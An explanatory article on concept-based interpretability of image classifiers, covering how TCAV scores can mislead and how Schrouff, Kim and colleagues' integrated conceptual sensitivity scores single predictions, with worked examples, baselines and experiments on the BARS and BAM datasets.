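# Local and global concept explanations in "Best of Both Worlds" by Schrouff, Kim and colleagues (2021)

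## How TCAV explains a class of predictions, and where its score fails

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to establish why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Most of its methods provide either local explanations, which account for a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, or global explanations, which account for a whole class of predictions, such as every case in which the model gives that diagnosis. The two can differ, since a model may rely on one symptom for most patients and on another for a particular patient.

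In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues tried to produce both local and global explanations with one method, using concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped". Jessica Schrouff and Sebastien Baur led the work, Been Kim was the last author, and the team came from Google Research, Google Health and DeepMind. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in June 2021. The second version, posted in January 2022, added a study with human users. The diagnosis question is their own motivating example, but their experiments use only synthetic and everyday images.

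Schrouff, Kim and colleagues built on integrated gradients, which explains one prediction at a time, and Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which explains a class of predictions. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), applies integrated gradients along TCAV's concept directions. They argue for ICS partly on the basis of a flaw they found in TCAV.

### From example pictures to a score

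Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* because the usual tools for explaining image classifiers worked on pixels. A saliency map shades each pixel of a picture by its importance to the prediction. A cat's ears may be brighter in one map than in another, so a user who wants to know how much ears matter to the class "cat" would have to judge from the maps picture by picture. The user also couldn't ask about a concept of their own choosing. TCAV lets the user pick the concept and gives one number for the class, without retraining the model.

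To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, for example, the user collects pictures of striped things and a contrast set of random pictures. The striped pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its labels. For some experiments, Kim and her coauthors used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

The user then runs both sets of pictures through the neural network, which computes in stages called layers, and records the numbers each picture produces at one layer, called its activations. If the layer has $m$ numbers, each picture's activations are a point in an $m$-dimensional space. The user then trains a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, to separate the points for striped pictures from the points for random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$, is the vector perpendicular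 to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

Now come the zebras. For a zebra picture $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a raw score for class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of that score to the concept $C$ is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(f_l(x))\cdot v_C$$

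In words, it is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activations move a tiny step in the "striped" direction. It already exists for each picture separately. TCAV then throws most of it away, keeping only the sign, and reports the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ for which the sign is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept doesn't consistently raise or lower the class score, and one near 0 usually means that it lowers it. Kim and colleagues mentioned in passing that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivities, but they preferred the share that are positive because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

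A CAV can be meaningless, because any two sets of pictures yield one, even two random sets. To guard against this, TCAV retrains the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random sets and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Concepts that fail the test are dropped from the analysis.

Schrouff and colleagues used a permutation test for the same purpose. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the concept data (samples drawn with replacement from the same pictures) and trained a CAV on each. For each resample, they also shuffled the "striped" and "random" labels ten times, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures, and trained CAVs on the shuffled versions. The scores from these CAVs form a null distribution, which shows the scores expected by chance from the same pictures. A real score counts as significant if it falls clearly outside that distribution.

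### Colour in the BARS images

Checking an explanation requires a model whose workings are already known. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) provided a very simple test bed in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Each image in their BARS dataset shows a single bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green. A network learns to name the orientation. To test whether it also depends on colour, one can repaint the bar and see whether the output changes.

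They defined the effect of a concept by that kind of intervention:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into the image while keeping everything else fixed. This differs from selecting the green bars already in the dataset, because green may be correlated with something else there.

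In one run, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so colour's true effect was zero, but TCAV gave it a score of 1.0. At a 60/40 split, the true effect was again 0.00 and the TCAV score was 0.76. With more lopsided colours, the network did use colour. The true effect was 0.58 at 99/1, and 0.39 when 99% of horizontal bars and half of vertical bars were red. The TCAV score at 99/1 was 1.00, the same as at 90/10, where the network ignored colour.

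Goyal and colleagues blamed confounding, since colour was correlated with orientation in the data and TCAV picked up the association. When they balanced the colours, TCAV correctly indicated that colour played no part. Their explanation implies that the problem should be fixed in the data.

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV also fails on a version of BARS where colour is independent of orientation, so there is no association to pick up. Their network identifies orientation without error and effectively ignores colour. Changing a bar's colour moves its output, a probability between 0 and 1, by 0.0011 on average. Yet colour got a significant TCAV score in two of the network's three layers. Across bootstrap resamples, scores for irrelevant concepts clustered at 0 or 1 instead of around 0.5 as one would hope, and could switch from one end to the other. That may also be why the balanced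 case looked harmless in 2019, since scores that jump between the two ends average out near the middle, though the comparison is loose because the two teams trained their own networks.

Kim was the first author of the TCAV paper. She later coauthored two papers that correct the method, first the one that introduced BARS and then "Best of Both Worlds" in 2021.

The BARS result makes sense because a network can encode a concept without using it. A network encodes colour if someone can read the colour from its activations, and it uses colour if its output changes when the colour does. In the orientation network, a linear classifier tells red from green perfectly at all three layers, yet the output hardly responds to colour. Training rewarded correct answers about orientation, which didn't require the network to erase colour.

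Networks don't always encode the concepts they don't use, so whether they do has to be tested. Schrouff's team also trained a network to name the colour, and in that network the orientation mostly disappeared. Classifiers trained to recover it reached 59%, 54% and 51% accuracy in successive layers, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of a CAV's classifier shows only whether a concept is encoded, and conceptual sensitivity was supposed to show whether the network uses it. For colour in BARS the sensitivity was presumably tiny, as it should be, and the error arose when TCAV kept only its sign and discarded its size.

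### Why the sign misleads

The problem is simplest at the last layer of a two-class network, where the output is $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$. Here $a$ is the vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is an increasing S-shaped function. The sensitivity to a concept is $\sigma'(w\cdot a+b)$ times $w\cdot v_C$. Since $\sigma'$ is positive everywhere, the sensitivity has the same sign as $w\cdot v_C$, which is the same for every picture. The TCAV score from a single run at this layer can therefore only be 0 or 1, never 0.5, even if the concept is irrelevant.

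Suppose there are two activations and $w=(1,0)$, so that only the first affects the output, while colour is encoded only in the second. A colour CAV estimated from finitely many pictures will be slightly off, say $(0.02, 0.9998)$. The sensitivity is then proportional to 0.02, and the TCAV score is 1. Another sample of pictures might give a CAV of $(-0.02, 0.9998)$ and a score of 0. An orientation CAV of $(1,0)$ has fifty times the sensitivity of the first colour CAV but also scores 1.

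Adding more random pictures makes the CAV itself more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Wenkmann and Garreau kept the number of concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, $N$. They assumed that the CAV converges to a limiting direction and proved, under other mild conditions, that its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as many random pictures gives a tenth of the variance. The sensitivity of any given picture is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

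The TCAV score may keep varying between runs even as the CAVs become more stable. Some pictures in the class may have a limiting sensitivity at or very near zero, and for these "borderline points" an arbitrarily small change in the CAV can flip the sign. Their contribution to the score's variance stays roughly constant while the rest shrinks. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and image-text models, with $N$ between 10 and 300 and fifty CAVs at each value. The variance of the CAVs fell as predicted in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most of them. A user could get a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next, and draw opposite conclusions.

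Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, gave a simple model of the same effect. For a fixed picture, treat the estimated sensitivity as a normally distributed quantity with true mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$ (this $\sigma$ is a noise level, unrelated to the S-shaped function above). The chance that it comes out positive is

$$P(S>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

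where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept is truly neutral, $\mu=0$ and the chance is one half at every sample size. The variance of the resulting 0-or-1 outcome is then 1/4, the largest possible for any quantity confined between 0 and 1.

Another consequence of the formula matters more for BARS. More data makes the score more stable but also more misleading, because a negligible influence ends up with the same score as a decisive one. If $\mu$ is positive but only one hundredth of $\sigma$, the chance of a positive sign is 0.54 with 100 samples, 0.84 with 10,000, and practically 1 with a million. A score whose sign is equally likely to be positive or negative averages 0.5 over many runs and should fail a significance test against that value, but a small, consistent influence passes. Such an influence probably contributes to the significant colour scores in BARS,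 while the jumps between 0 and 1 look like random signs.

To fix this, Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the hard count with a smooth one. Each picture contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is its sensitivity, instead of 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise. A large positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, a large negative one as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about one half. The constant $\alpha$ controls how steep the transition is. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score approaches the original TCAV score, and as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, every concept's score approaches 0.5.

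Schrouff, Kim and colleagues derive two settings for $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\sqrt{N}/\sigma$, the score for a picture equals the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the data and an uninformative prior. With $\alpha=\sqrt{N/(s-1)}/\sigma$, a single CAV reproduces the expected result of averaging $s$ separate TCAV runs, with about a third less variance. For a whole class, they first divide each picture's sensitivity by its standard error, because noise in the CAV affects some pictures more than others.

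To get a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed set of random images over several runs and averaging the results, as Kim's team did. Schnoor and colleagues disagree, arguing that smaller batches make the CAVs noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. For example, if one CAV trained on all the data would give a positive sign with probability 0.66, splitting the data into five batches lowers the expected score to 0.57. Both groups agree that a single run with a hard count is unreliable, and they differ only on how to use the images.

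With the probability setting, α-TCAV would help less with the colour of the bars than one might hope. For a truly neutral concept, the score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every sample size, so its variance stays at 1/12, which is still better than 1/4. For a concept with a trivial positive influence, the score still climbs to 1 as data accumulates. This is correct behaviour, because the score measures confidence about the sign of the influence, not its size. A fixed $\alpha$ would keep such a concept near 0.5, but someone would have to decide how large a sensitivity is large enough to matter. The alternative is to keep the magnitude and report it, as ICS does. Kim and her coauthors mentioned this option in 2017 but did not pursue it.

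### What a CAV may fail to represent

Everything so far assumes that a CAV labelled "red" represents red. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested that assumption with a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain several small shapes of controlled colour, texture and position. They found three ways the assumption can fail, each of which can distort a TCAV score.

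One failure is entanglement, where the CAV for one concept also captures part of another. In one version of Elements, the only red shapes were triangles. The team trained a network on it and tested the class "striped triangles", which depends on stripes and shape but not colour. Red still received a high TCAV score. The network had classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red; the CAV for red had also captured some of "triangle". Even in ordinary conditions, the CAV for red pointed partly away from blue and green, since a shape has only one colour. Kim's team had seen something similar before but hadn't treated it as a fault. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

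CAVs also change meaning from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues called two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has the same effect, further on, as adding the other at a later layer. They proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is linear apart from a repeating component whose period is exactly the CAV. There is no reason to expect real networks to meet this condition, so a concept's scores at different layers can contradict each other. For one class in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. Outright contradiction was uncommon. On an agreement scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,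 but 23% and 14% of the concept-class pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. Testing a single layer cannot show whether a pair is among them.

The remaining problem is that a CAV can encode where a concept appears in the image. If the example pictures happen to show stripes mostly on the left, the CAV comes to mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson's team built such CAVs on purpose to test whether a network responds to a concept differently in different parts of the image. They advise computing CAVs at several layers, comparing related concepts' CAVs for overlap, and mapping where in the image each CAV has its weight. In their practical example, a skin-lesion classifier, the choice of contrast pictures alone changed what a CAV meant.

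These faults come from the direction $v_C$ itself, not from counting signs, so neither a smoother count nor a score that keeps the magnitude removes them. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to their own method, which starts from the same CAVs.

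## How integrated conceptual sensitivity scores one prediction

Conceptual sensitivity (CS) gives each picture its own number, but that number can fail to explain a single prediction because of a problem called gradient saturation. CS is a slope, and slopes flatten when a network is nearly certain. If a network gives a photograph a 99.8% probability of showing a zebra, a small step towards "striped" can hardly raise that probability. CS is then close to zero, even if the stripes are the whole reason for the prediction.

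In the first version of their paper, Schrouff and colleagues denied that CS is a local explanation, because it describes what a small change would do, not how much the concept contributed to the decision. In the second version, they accepted it as a local explanation but still objected that saturation makes it unreliable.

### From pixels to concepts

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients (IG) in 2017 to get round saturation. Their method explains the prediction for an input $x$ by comparing it with a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way. Feature $i$, which might be one pixel, gets the score

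$$\mathrm{IG}_i^k(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of the output $F_k$ for class $k$ with respect to that feature, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved. Averaging helps because the path usually crosses the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at the end point doesn't reflect. For example, a network might have a single input $x$ and the output $\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the last section. At $x=6$ the slope is only 0.002, but the IG score from a baseline of 0 is the full rise in the output, $\sigma(6)-\sigma(0)=0.498$.

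With many features, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^k(x,x')=F_k(x)-F_k(x')$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At any point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times its distance. Integrating that rate along the path gives the total change in the output. A feature that the output doesn't depend on scores zero.

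Nothing here requires the features to be pixels. One can treat the activations $a=f_l(x)$ at some layer as the input and the rest of the network, $h_k$, as the function. IG then divides the credit among the layer's numbers. A single number in a layer rarely means much to a person, though, and a concept corresponds to a direction that mixes many of them. Schrouff and colleagues therefore project both parts of the formula onto the concept activation vector (CAV) $v_C$, scaled to length 1:

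$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a')=\big[(a-a')\cdot v_C\big]\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,d\alpha$$

This is integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). The bracket measures how much further the picture lies in the "striped" direction than the baseline does. The integral is the average of CS along the path. If we rotate the layer's axes so that one lies along the CAV, ICS is the IG score for that axis, and the scores for the other axes add up to the rest of the change in output. For a global score, Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over a class's pictures.

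A positive ICS can mean either that the picture has more of the concept than the baseline and the concept raises the output, or that the picture has less of the concept and the concept lowers the output. For example, if stripes lower the output for "horse", a plain brown horse may get a positive score for "striped" because its lack of stripes supports the prediction. Reversing the CAV flips the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same as long as the baseline does not change. The score therefore applies to the whole axis from "not striped" to "striped", and a user has to check the sign of the bracket to see whether the picture has more or less of the concept than the baseline.

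An ICS score could in principle exceed 1, unlike a probability, because a large positive credit on one axis can offset a large negative one on another. Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

### A worked example

At the last layer of a two-class network the integral has an exact solution. The output is $\sigma(z)$, where $z=w\cdot a+b$ is the raw score, or logit. Take as the baseline the nearest point at which the network is undecided, so that its output is 0.5. That point lies straight back along the weights, which gives

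$$a-a'=\frac{z\,w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The bracket in the ICS formula is therefore $z\,(w\cdot v_C)/\|w\|^2$. Along the path the logit climbs evenly from 0 to $z$, so the average slope of $\sigma$ is $(\sigma(z)-0.5)/z$, and the integral is that slope times $w\cdot v_C$. When the two factors are multiplied, $z$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C=\left(\frac{w\cdot v_C}{\|w\|}\right)^2\big(\sigma(z)-0.5\big)$$

The term in the large brackets is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. If the weights are $(3,4)$ and the bias is zero, a concept with the CAV $(1,0)$ has a squared cosine of 0.36, and one with the CAV $(0.8,0.6)$ has a squared cosine of 0.92.

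| | Logit 2 | Logit 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Rise above 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.498 |
| CS of the probability, CAV (1, 0) | 0.315 | 0.007 |
| ICS, CAV (1, 0) | 0.137 | 0.179 |
| ICS, CAV (0.8, 0.6) | 0.351 | 0.459 |

As the network becomes more confident, CS for the first concept falls to about a fortieth of its value, while ICS rises by about a third. Measuring CS on the logit, as Schrouff and colleagues do in their appendix, avoids this drop, but at this layer it gives $w\cdot v_C=3$ for every picture and so can't distinguish one prediction from another.

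The two ICS scores at logit 2 add up to 0.488, although the output rose by only 0.381, because the CAVs are about 37 degrees apart and the part they share counts twice. If the second CAV had been $(0,1)$, at a right angle to the first, the scores would have added up exactly to the rise in output. Completeness thus holds for a full set of perpendicular directions, but people don't choose concepts that way. The CAVs for "red" and "blue" or "horse" and "zebra" will usually overlap, so ICS scores are not shares of a prediction.

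Squaring the cosine makes ICS more sensible than a count of signs for irrelevant concepts. In the last section, a slightly misplaced colour CAV of $(0.02, 0.9998)$ in a network with weights $(1,0)$ got a TCAV score of 1. Its squared cosine with the weights is 0.0004, so its ICS can never exceed 0.0002. But squaring also lets errors in the CAV of a relevant concept shrink that concept's score, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a poor estimate could make it dramatically small. If the true CAV lies along the weights and the estimate is 60 degrees off, the score drops to a quarter of what it should be.

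In this closed form, a picture affects the score only through its predicted probability. Activations of $(0.667,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$ both give a logit of 2, so both get 0.137 for the concept $(1,0)$, even though the second picture has no activation in that direction. The concepts also rank in the same order for any two pictures, so the explanation is hardly local. This happens because the baseline moves with the picture, always in the direction of the weights. With a baseline fixed at $(0,0)$, the first picture would have scored 0.381 and the second zero.

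### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline determines what ICS explains about a prediction. With a black or white image, ICS explains why the output differs from the output for a blank image. Schrouff and colleagues pass the blank image through the network and use its activations at the chosen layer as $a'$. They also list random noise and the pixel-by-pixel mean or median of the data as possible baselines. A blank image doesn't always produce a neutral prediction, though. Their network for the orientation of coloured bars gives a white image a 100% probability of being vertical. The maximum-entropy baseline, used in the worked example, avoids this problem by searching for nearby activations for which the network favours no class. ICS then explains why the network favours one class for the actual input.

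The other baselines that they propose start from the picture's own activations and change only the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a chosen amount $\lambda$ of the CAV:

$$a'=a-\lambda v_C$$

The concept-occluding baseline moves each picture's activations along the CAV until they reach the boundary of the linear classifier that produced the CAV, so the distance varies by picture. At the boundary, the classifier's output favors neither the presence nor the absence of the concept. For a picture on the "not striped" side, this means moving towards stripes. Moving twice as far reflects the activations across the boundary, giving them as much of the opposite concept as they had of the original.

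With these baselines the integral disappears. Since $a-a'=\lambda v_C$, the path runs along the CAV and nowhere else. Every direction perpendicular to the CAV has moved by zero and gets zero credit, so by completeness the CAV gets all of it:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a')=h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v_C)$$

This version of ICS is the model's output before removing the concept minus its output after. It applies at any layer and for any number of classes, and is probably the easiest version to explain to someone who doesn't know what a gradient is.

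It is hard to choose $\lambda$, which sets how much of the concept to remove. In the network with weights $(3,4)$, activations of $(0.4,0.2)$ again give a logit of 2. For the CAV $(1,0)$, the ICS is 0.035 at $\lambda=0.1$, 0.191 at $\lambda=0.4$ and 0.863 at $\lambda=2$. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that a small $\lambda$ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one makes every direction look relevant. For example, at $\lambda=100$ the misplaced colour CAV would shift the logit by 2, enough to lower a probability from 0.881 to 0.5. They used $\lambda=100$ in some of their experiments, though whether that is a large step depends on the length of the CAV and the spread of the activations. They left tuning $\lambda$ to future work.

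Concept-forgetting can also bring saturation back. For activations of $(0.4,1.2)$, which give a logit of 6, removing the same 0.4 of the concept lowers the output by only 0.006. That small drop is defensible because the remaining evidence is enough for a confident prediction. But it measures something different from the maximum-entropy score of 0.179, so a user who compares ICS values across pictures has to know which kind of score they are looking at.

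Schrouff and colleagues caution that the difference between the prediction before and after subtracting a CAV is not a causal effect. A causal effect in Goyal and colleagues' sense requires a change to the image itself, whereas subtracting a CAV changes only the activations, and there may be no image that produces the new ones. Even if there is, it may not be the original image with the concept removed. Schrouff and colleagues constructed an input that looked identical to the original but had the mirror-image activations, which reversed the concept classifier's output while the network's prediction stayed the same. Moving along a CAV can evidently change the concept classifier's output without changing anything a person would recognise as the concept.

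### Computing cost

CS takes one gradient per picture, whereas ICS takes one at each of many points along the path. Schrouff and colleagues mention both 50 and 100 points. A computer can process the points as a single batch because they don't depend on one another, and the researchers expect most PCs with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory to handle this. Large networks may be a problem, because some layers have hundreds of thousands of activations and the interpolated copies may not all fit in memory. The closed forms don't need these copies because they don't use the path.

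Far fewer points may be enough. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) computed a similar integral and tested how many steps it needs. Reducing the steps from 300 to 20 changed their concept scores by an average of 0.002 or less in each of three networks. For the slowest network, it cut the time to score one concept on 200 pictures at seven layers from almost 24 minutes to three and a half.

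### Later local concept scores

Later researchers have changed different parts of this procedure. None of the three papers below tests its method against ICS, so the comparison has to rely mainly on the formulas.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop the assumption that a concept is a straight direction. They name the ICS paper among the works that make it, but their experiments compare Concept Gradient only with TCAV and one causal method. In place of a CAV they train a second network, $g$, to recognise the concept, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the network they want to explain. If $f$ is the output, the score for one concept is

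$$\mathrm{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla g(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}$$

The score estimates how fast the output changes per unit change in the concept when the input moves in the direction that changes the concept fastest. That direction, $\nabla g(x)$, can differ between inputs. If $g$ is linear, the direction is the same everywhere, and the score equals CS up to a scaling factor.

On a toy problem where the concepts were sine waves of the inputs and the true slopes were known, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 to 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. A second test used photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. For one network, Concept Gradient's 30 highest-scoring attributes included 98% of those the bird had, compared with 73% for TCAV. This test is weaker than it looks, because a method can score well by finding attributes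 that are present, whether or not the network uses them.

Concept Gradient is still a slope at a single point, so the saturation objection applies to it as much as to CS. Bai and colleagues did encounter overlapping concepts, and tried scoring all the concepts jointly. In one toy case, the output is $x_0+x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0=x_0$ and $c_1=x_0+0.1x_1$. Both concepts get about 1 when scored separately, but $-9$ and 10 when scored jointly, because the output equals $-9c_0+10c_1$. The joint scores are exact, but few people would accept them as an explanation. Joint scoring also cut the 98% on the birds to 31%, so double counting may be the smaller problem.

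Another way to handle overlap is to break the activations down into concepts before scoring any of them. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) approximate an image's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, then apply standard attribution methods, including IG and occlusion, to the weights. Because IG satisfies completeness, its scores add up to the change in output between a zero baseline and the reconstructed activations. However, the reconstruction is only approximate, and people have to work out what the concepts mean because an algorithm finds them.

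The logit is a linear function of the penultimate layer's activations, so at that layer IG, occlusion and two other methods all rank concepts by the amount present times the concept's effect on the logit. Fel and colleagues also proved that this ranking is the best possible on three tests that remove or add concepts and track the logit. The raw gradient leaves out the amount present and is the same for every picture, just like CS on the logit. Their paper arrives at the same idea of applying IG to concepts but doesn't cite the ICS paper. Its theorems don't carry over directly to ICS, because ICS scores separately trained CAVs and usually works with probabilities.

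The local scores also help explain the network's mistakes. Schrouff, Kim and colleagues grouped the pictures of a class by each picture's most important concept and measured how often the network was right in each group. For "lemon", the most important concept was peel texture in 90% of pictures. Where it was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network classified one orange as a "lemon" because of its peel.

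Visual-TCAV also shows where in the picture a concept appears, which ICS does not. In the 2026 version of their paper, De Santis and colleagues use a CAV to map where the network detects the concept. They compute IG of the logit with respect to the layer's activations, using an all-zero baseline, and keep only the positive credits. The concept's score is the credit inside the mapped area, with more weight on the parts of the layer that respond to the concept. When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

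Visual-TCAV discards negative credits, so unlike ICS, it can't show that a concept counts against a prediction. It also rescales the credits so that they always total 1 for the class with the largest gain in logit, which means a low-confidence prediction and a near-certain one can get the same scores. Like ICS, it doesn't divide a prediction into shares, and De Santis and colleagues state that scores for related concepts such as "car" and "wheel" shouldn't be added.

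They don't cite the ICS paper either, but their main experiment is relevant to the reason for ICS. They trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some of which carried a letter tag for the class, and then swapped the tags to test which networks relied on them. TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags in every network trained with tags, even where accuracy collapsed after the swap. The Visual-TCAV scores mostly followed the accuracy, falling for the objects and rising for the tags as the networks came to depend on the tags. The exception was the zebra tag, which the networks largely ignored and Visual-TCAV scored near zero. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures classified anything without a taxi or cucumber tag as a zebra.

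## Tests on images and with users

Schrouff and colleagues also tested ICS on networks where they already knew which concepts mattered. They mainly used averaged ICS, the mean of the local scores over a class's images.

To measure how well a global score separates the concepts a network needs from those it doesn't, they used the model contrast score (MCS), which Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim introduced in 2019. MCS compares two networks trained on the same pictures. Network $F_1$ has the concept $C$ as one of its possible answers, while $F_2$ has a different task for which $C$ is irrelevant. If $T_k(C;F)$ is the concept's global score for class $k$ in network $F$, then

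$$\mathrm{MCS}_C=T_C(C;F_1)-\max_k T_k(C;F_2)$$

The scores cover only pictures that the network classified correctly, which keeps the network's own mistakes out of the comparison.

The ideal MCS depends on the method. For TCAV it is 0.5, because a needed concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For averaged ICS, an irrelevant concept should score 0, and a larger MCS is better. We would therefore learn little from comparing a median of 0.7 for one method with 0.5 for the other. It is fairer to compare how much each score changes when we retrain the CAV on a new resample of the concept pictures.

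### Coloured bars and pasted objects

In BARS, the colour network and the orientation network serve as each other's contrast. TCAV's median MCS at successive layers was 0, 0 and 1 for orientation, and 0.93, 0 and 1 for colour. In five of these six cases the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1, and in the sixth every value was about 0. An MCS of 1 is as wrong as an MCS of 0 here. If the concept scores 1 in the network that depends on it, an MCS of 0 means that it also scores 1 in the other network, and an MCS of 1 means that it scores 0 there, as if it counted against the prediction.

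Averaged ICS was much steadier. With a black image as the baseline, the medians lay between 0.33 and 0.56, and the widest interval spanned 0.18. With the maximum-entropy baseline, they lay between 0.34 and 0.47, close to the highest value expected, since the output starts at 0.5 and can rise only to 1. The local scores were also sensible. In the orientation network's third layer, orientation scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones, and colour scored about zero.

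BAM is a harder test. Its makers pasted ten kinds of object from one set of photographs onto ten kinds of scene from another, and balanced the combinations so that the object does not predict the scene. Schrouff and colleagues trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The table gives the median MCS at the last layer of one architecture, ResNet50, with TCAV's 95% interval in brackets.

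| Concept | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0 to 0.89) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0 to 0.07) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

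No ICS interval at this layer is wider than 0.11. All three baselines separate the network that requires the concept from the one that doesn't, but the size of the score depends almost entirely on the baseline. With ten classes, the maximum-entropy baseline gives each class a probability of 0.1. A confident prediction is about 0.9 above that, so a score of 0.05 attributes only about 6% of the increase to the concept.

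The high concept-forgetting scores come from a step of $\lambda=100$. If that step were large enough to inflate every concept's score, it would do so in both networks, and the increases would largely cancel out in the MCS.

The scores are lower in earlier layers. In the last block of convolutions, the concept-forgetting baseline still gives scores of 0.48 to 0.75, but the black baseline gives at most 0.08 and the maximum entropy baseline's scores round to zero. One block earlier, the black baseline gives at most 0.02. In the earliest block tested, even the concept-forgetting intervals include zero for five of the six concepts.

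For objects, low scores in early layers may be correct, because linear classifiers mostly fail to detect objects there, leaving no usable CAV. But the classifiers detect scenes well in these layers, and TCAV sometimes does better than ICS on scenes. For "bedroom" in the earliest block, TCAV's MCS was 0.55, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.69 around the ideal value. The MCS for ICS was 0.10, with an equally wide interval that included zero. The evidence that ICS is the more stable score is therefore strong at the last layer but weak in the early ones.

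### Too few concept pictures

Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the fading comes mainly from having too few concept pictures for the number of activations. When a layer has far more activations than there are pictures, many directions separate the "bird" pictures from the rest, and each resample gives a different one. Most of these directions are poorly aligned with the direction the network uses, so ICS shrinks.

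Schrouff, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer pictures per activation on BARS. When they reduced the ratio from 30 to 0.1, the MCS fell from 45% to 15%. In the closed form for the last layer, ICS depends on a squared cosine, so a drop to a third corresponds to a CAV that points about 55 degrees away from the correct direction. Realistic cases can have far fewer pictures per activation than this test. The ImageNet concepts had about 100 pictures each, and some layers of ResNet50 have hundreds of thousands of activations, which gives less than one picture per thousand activations.

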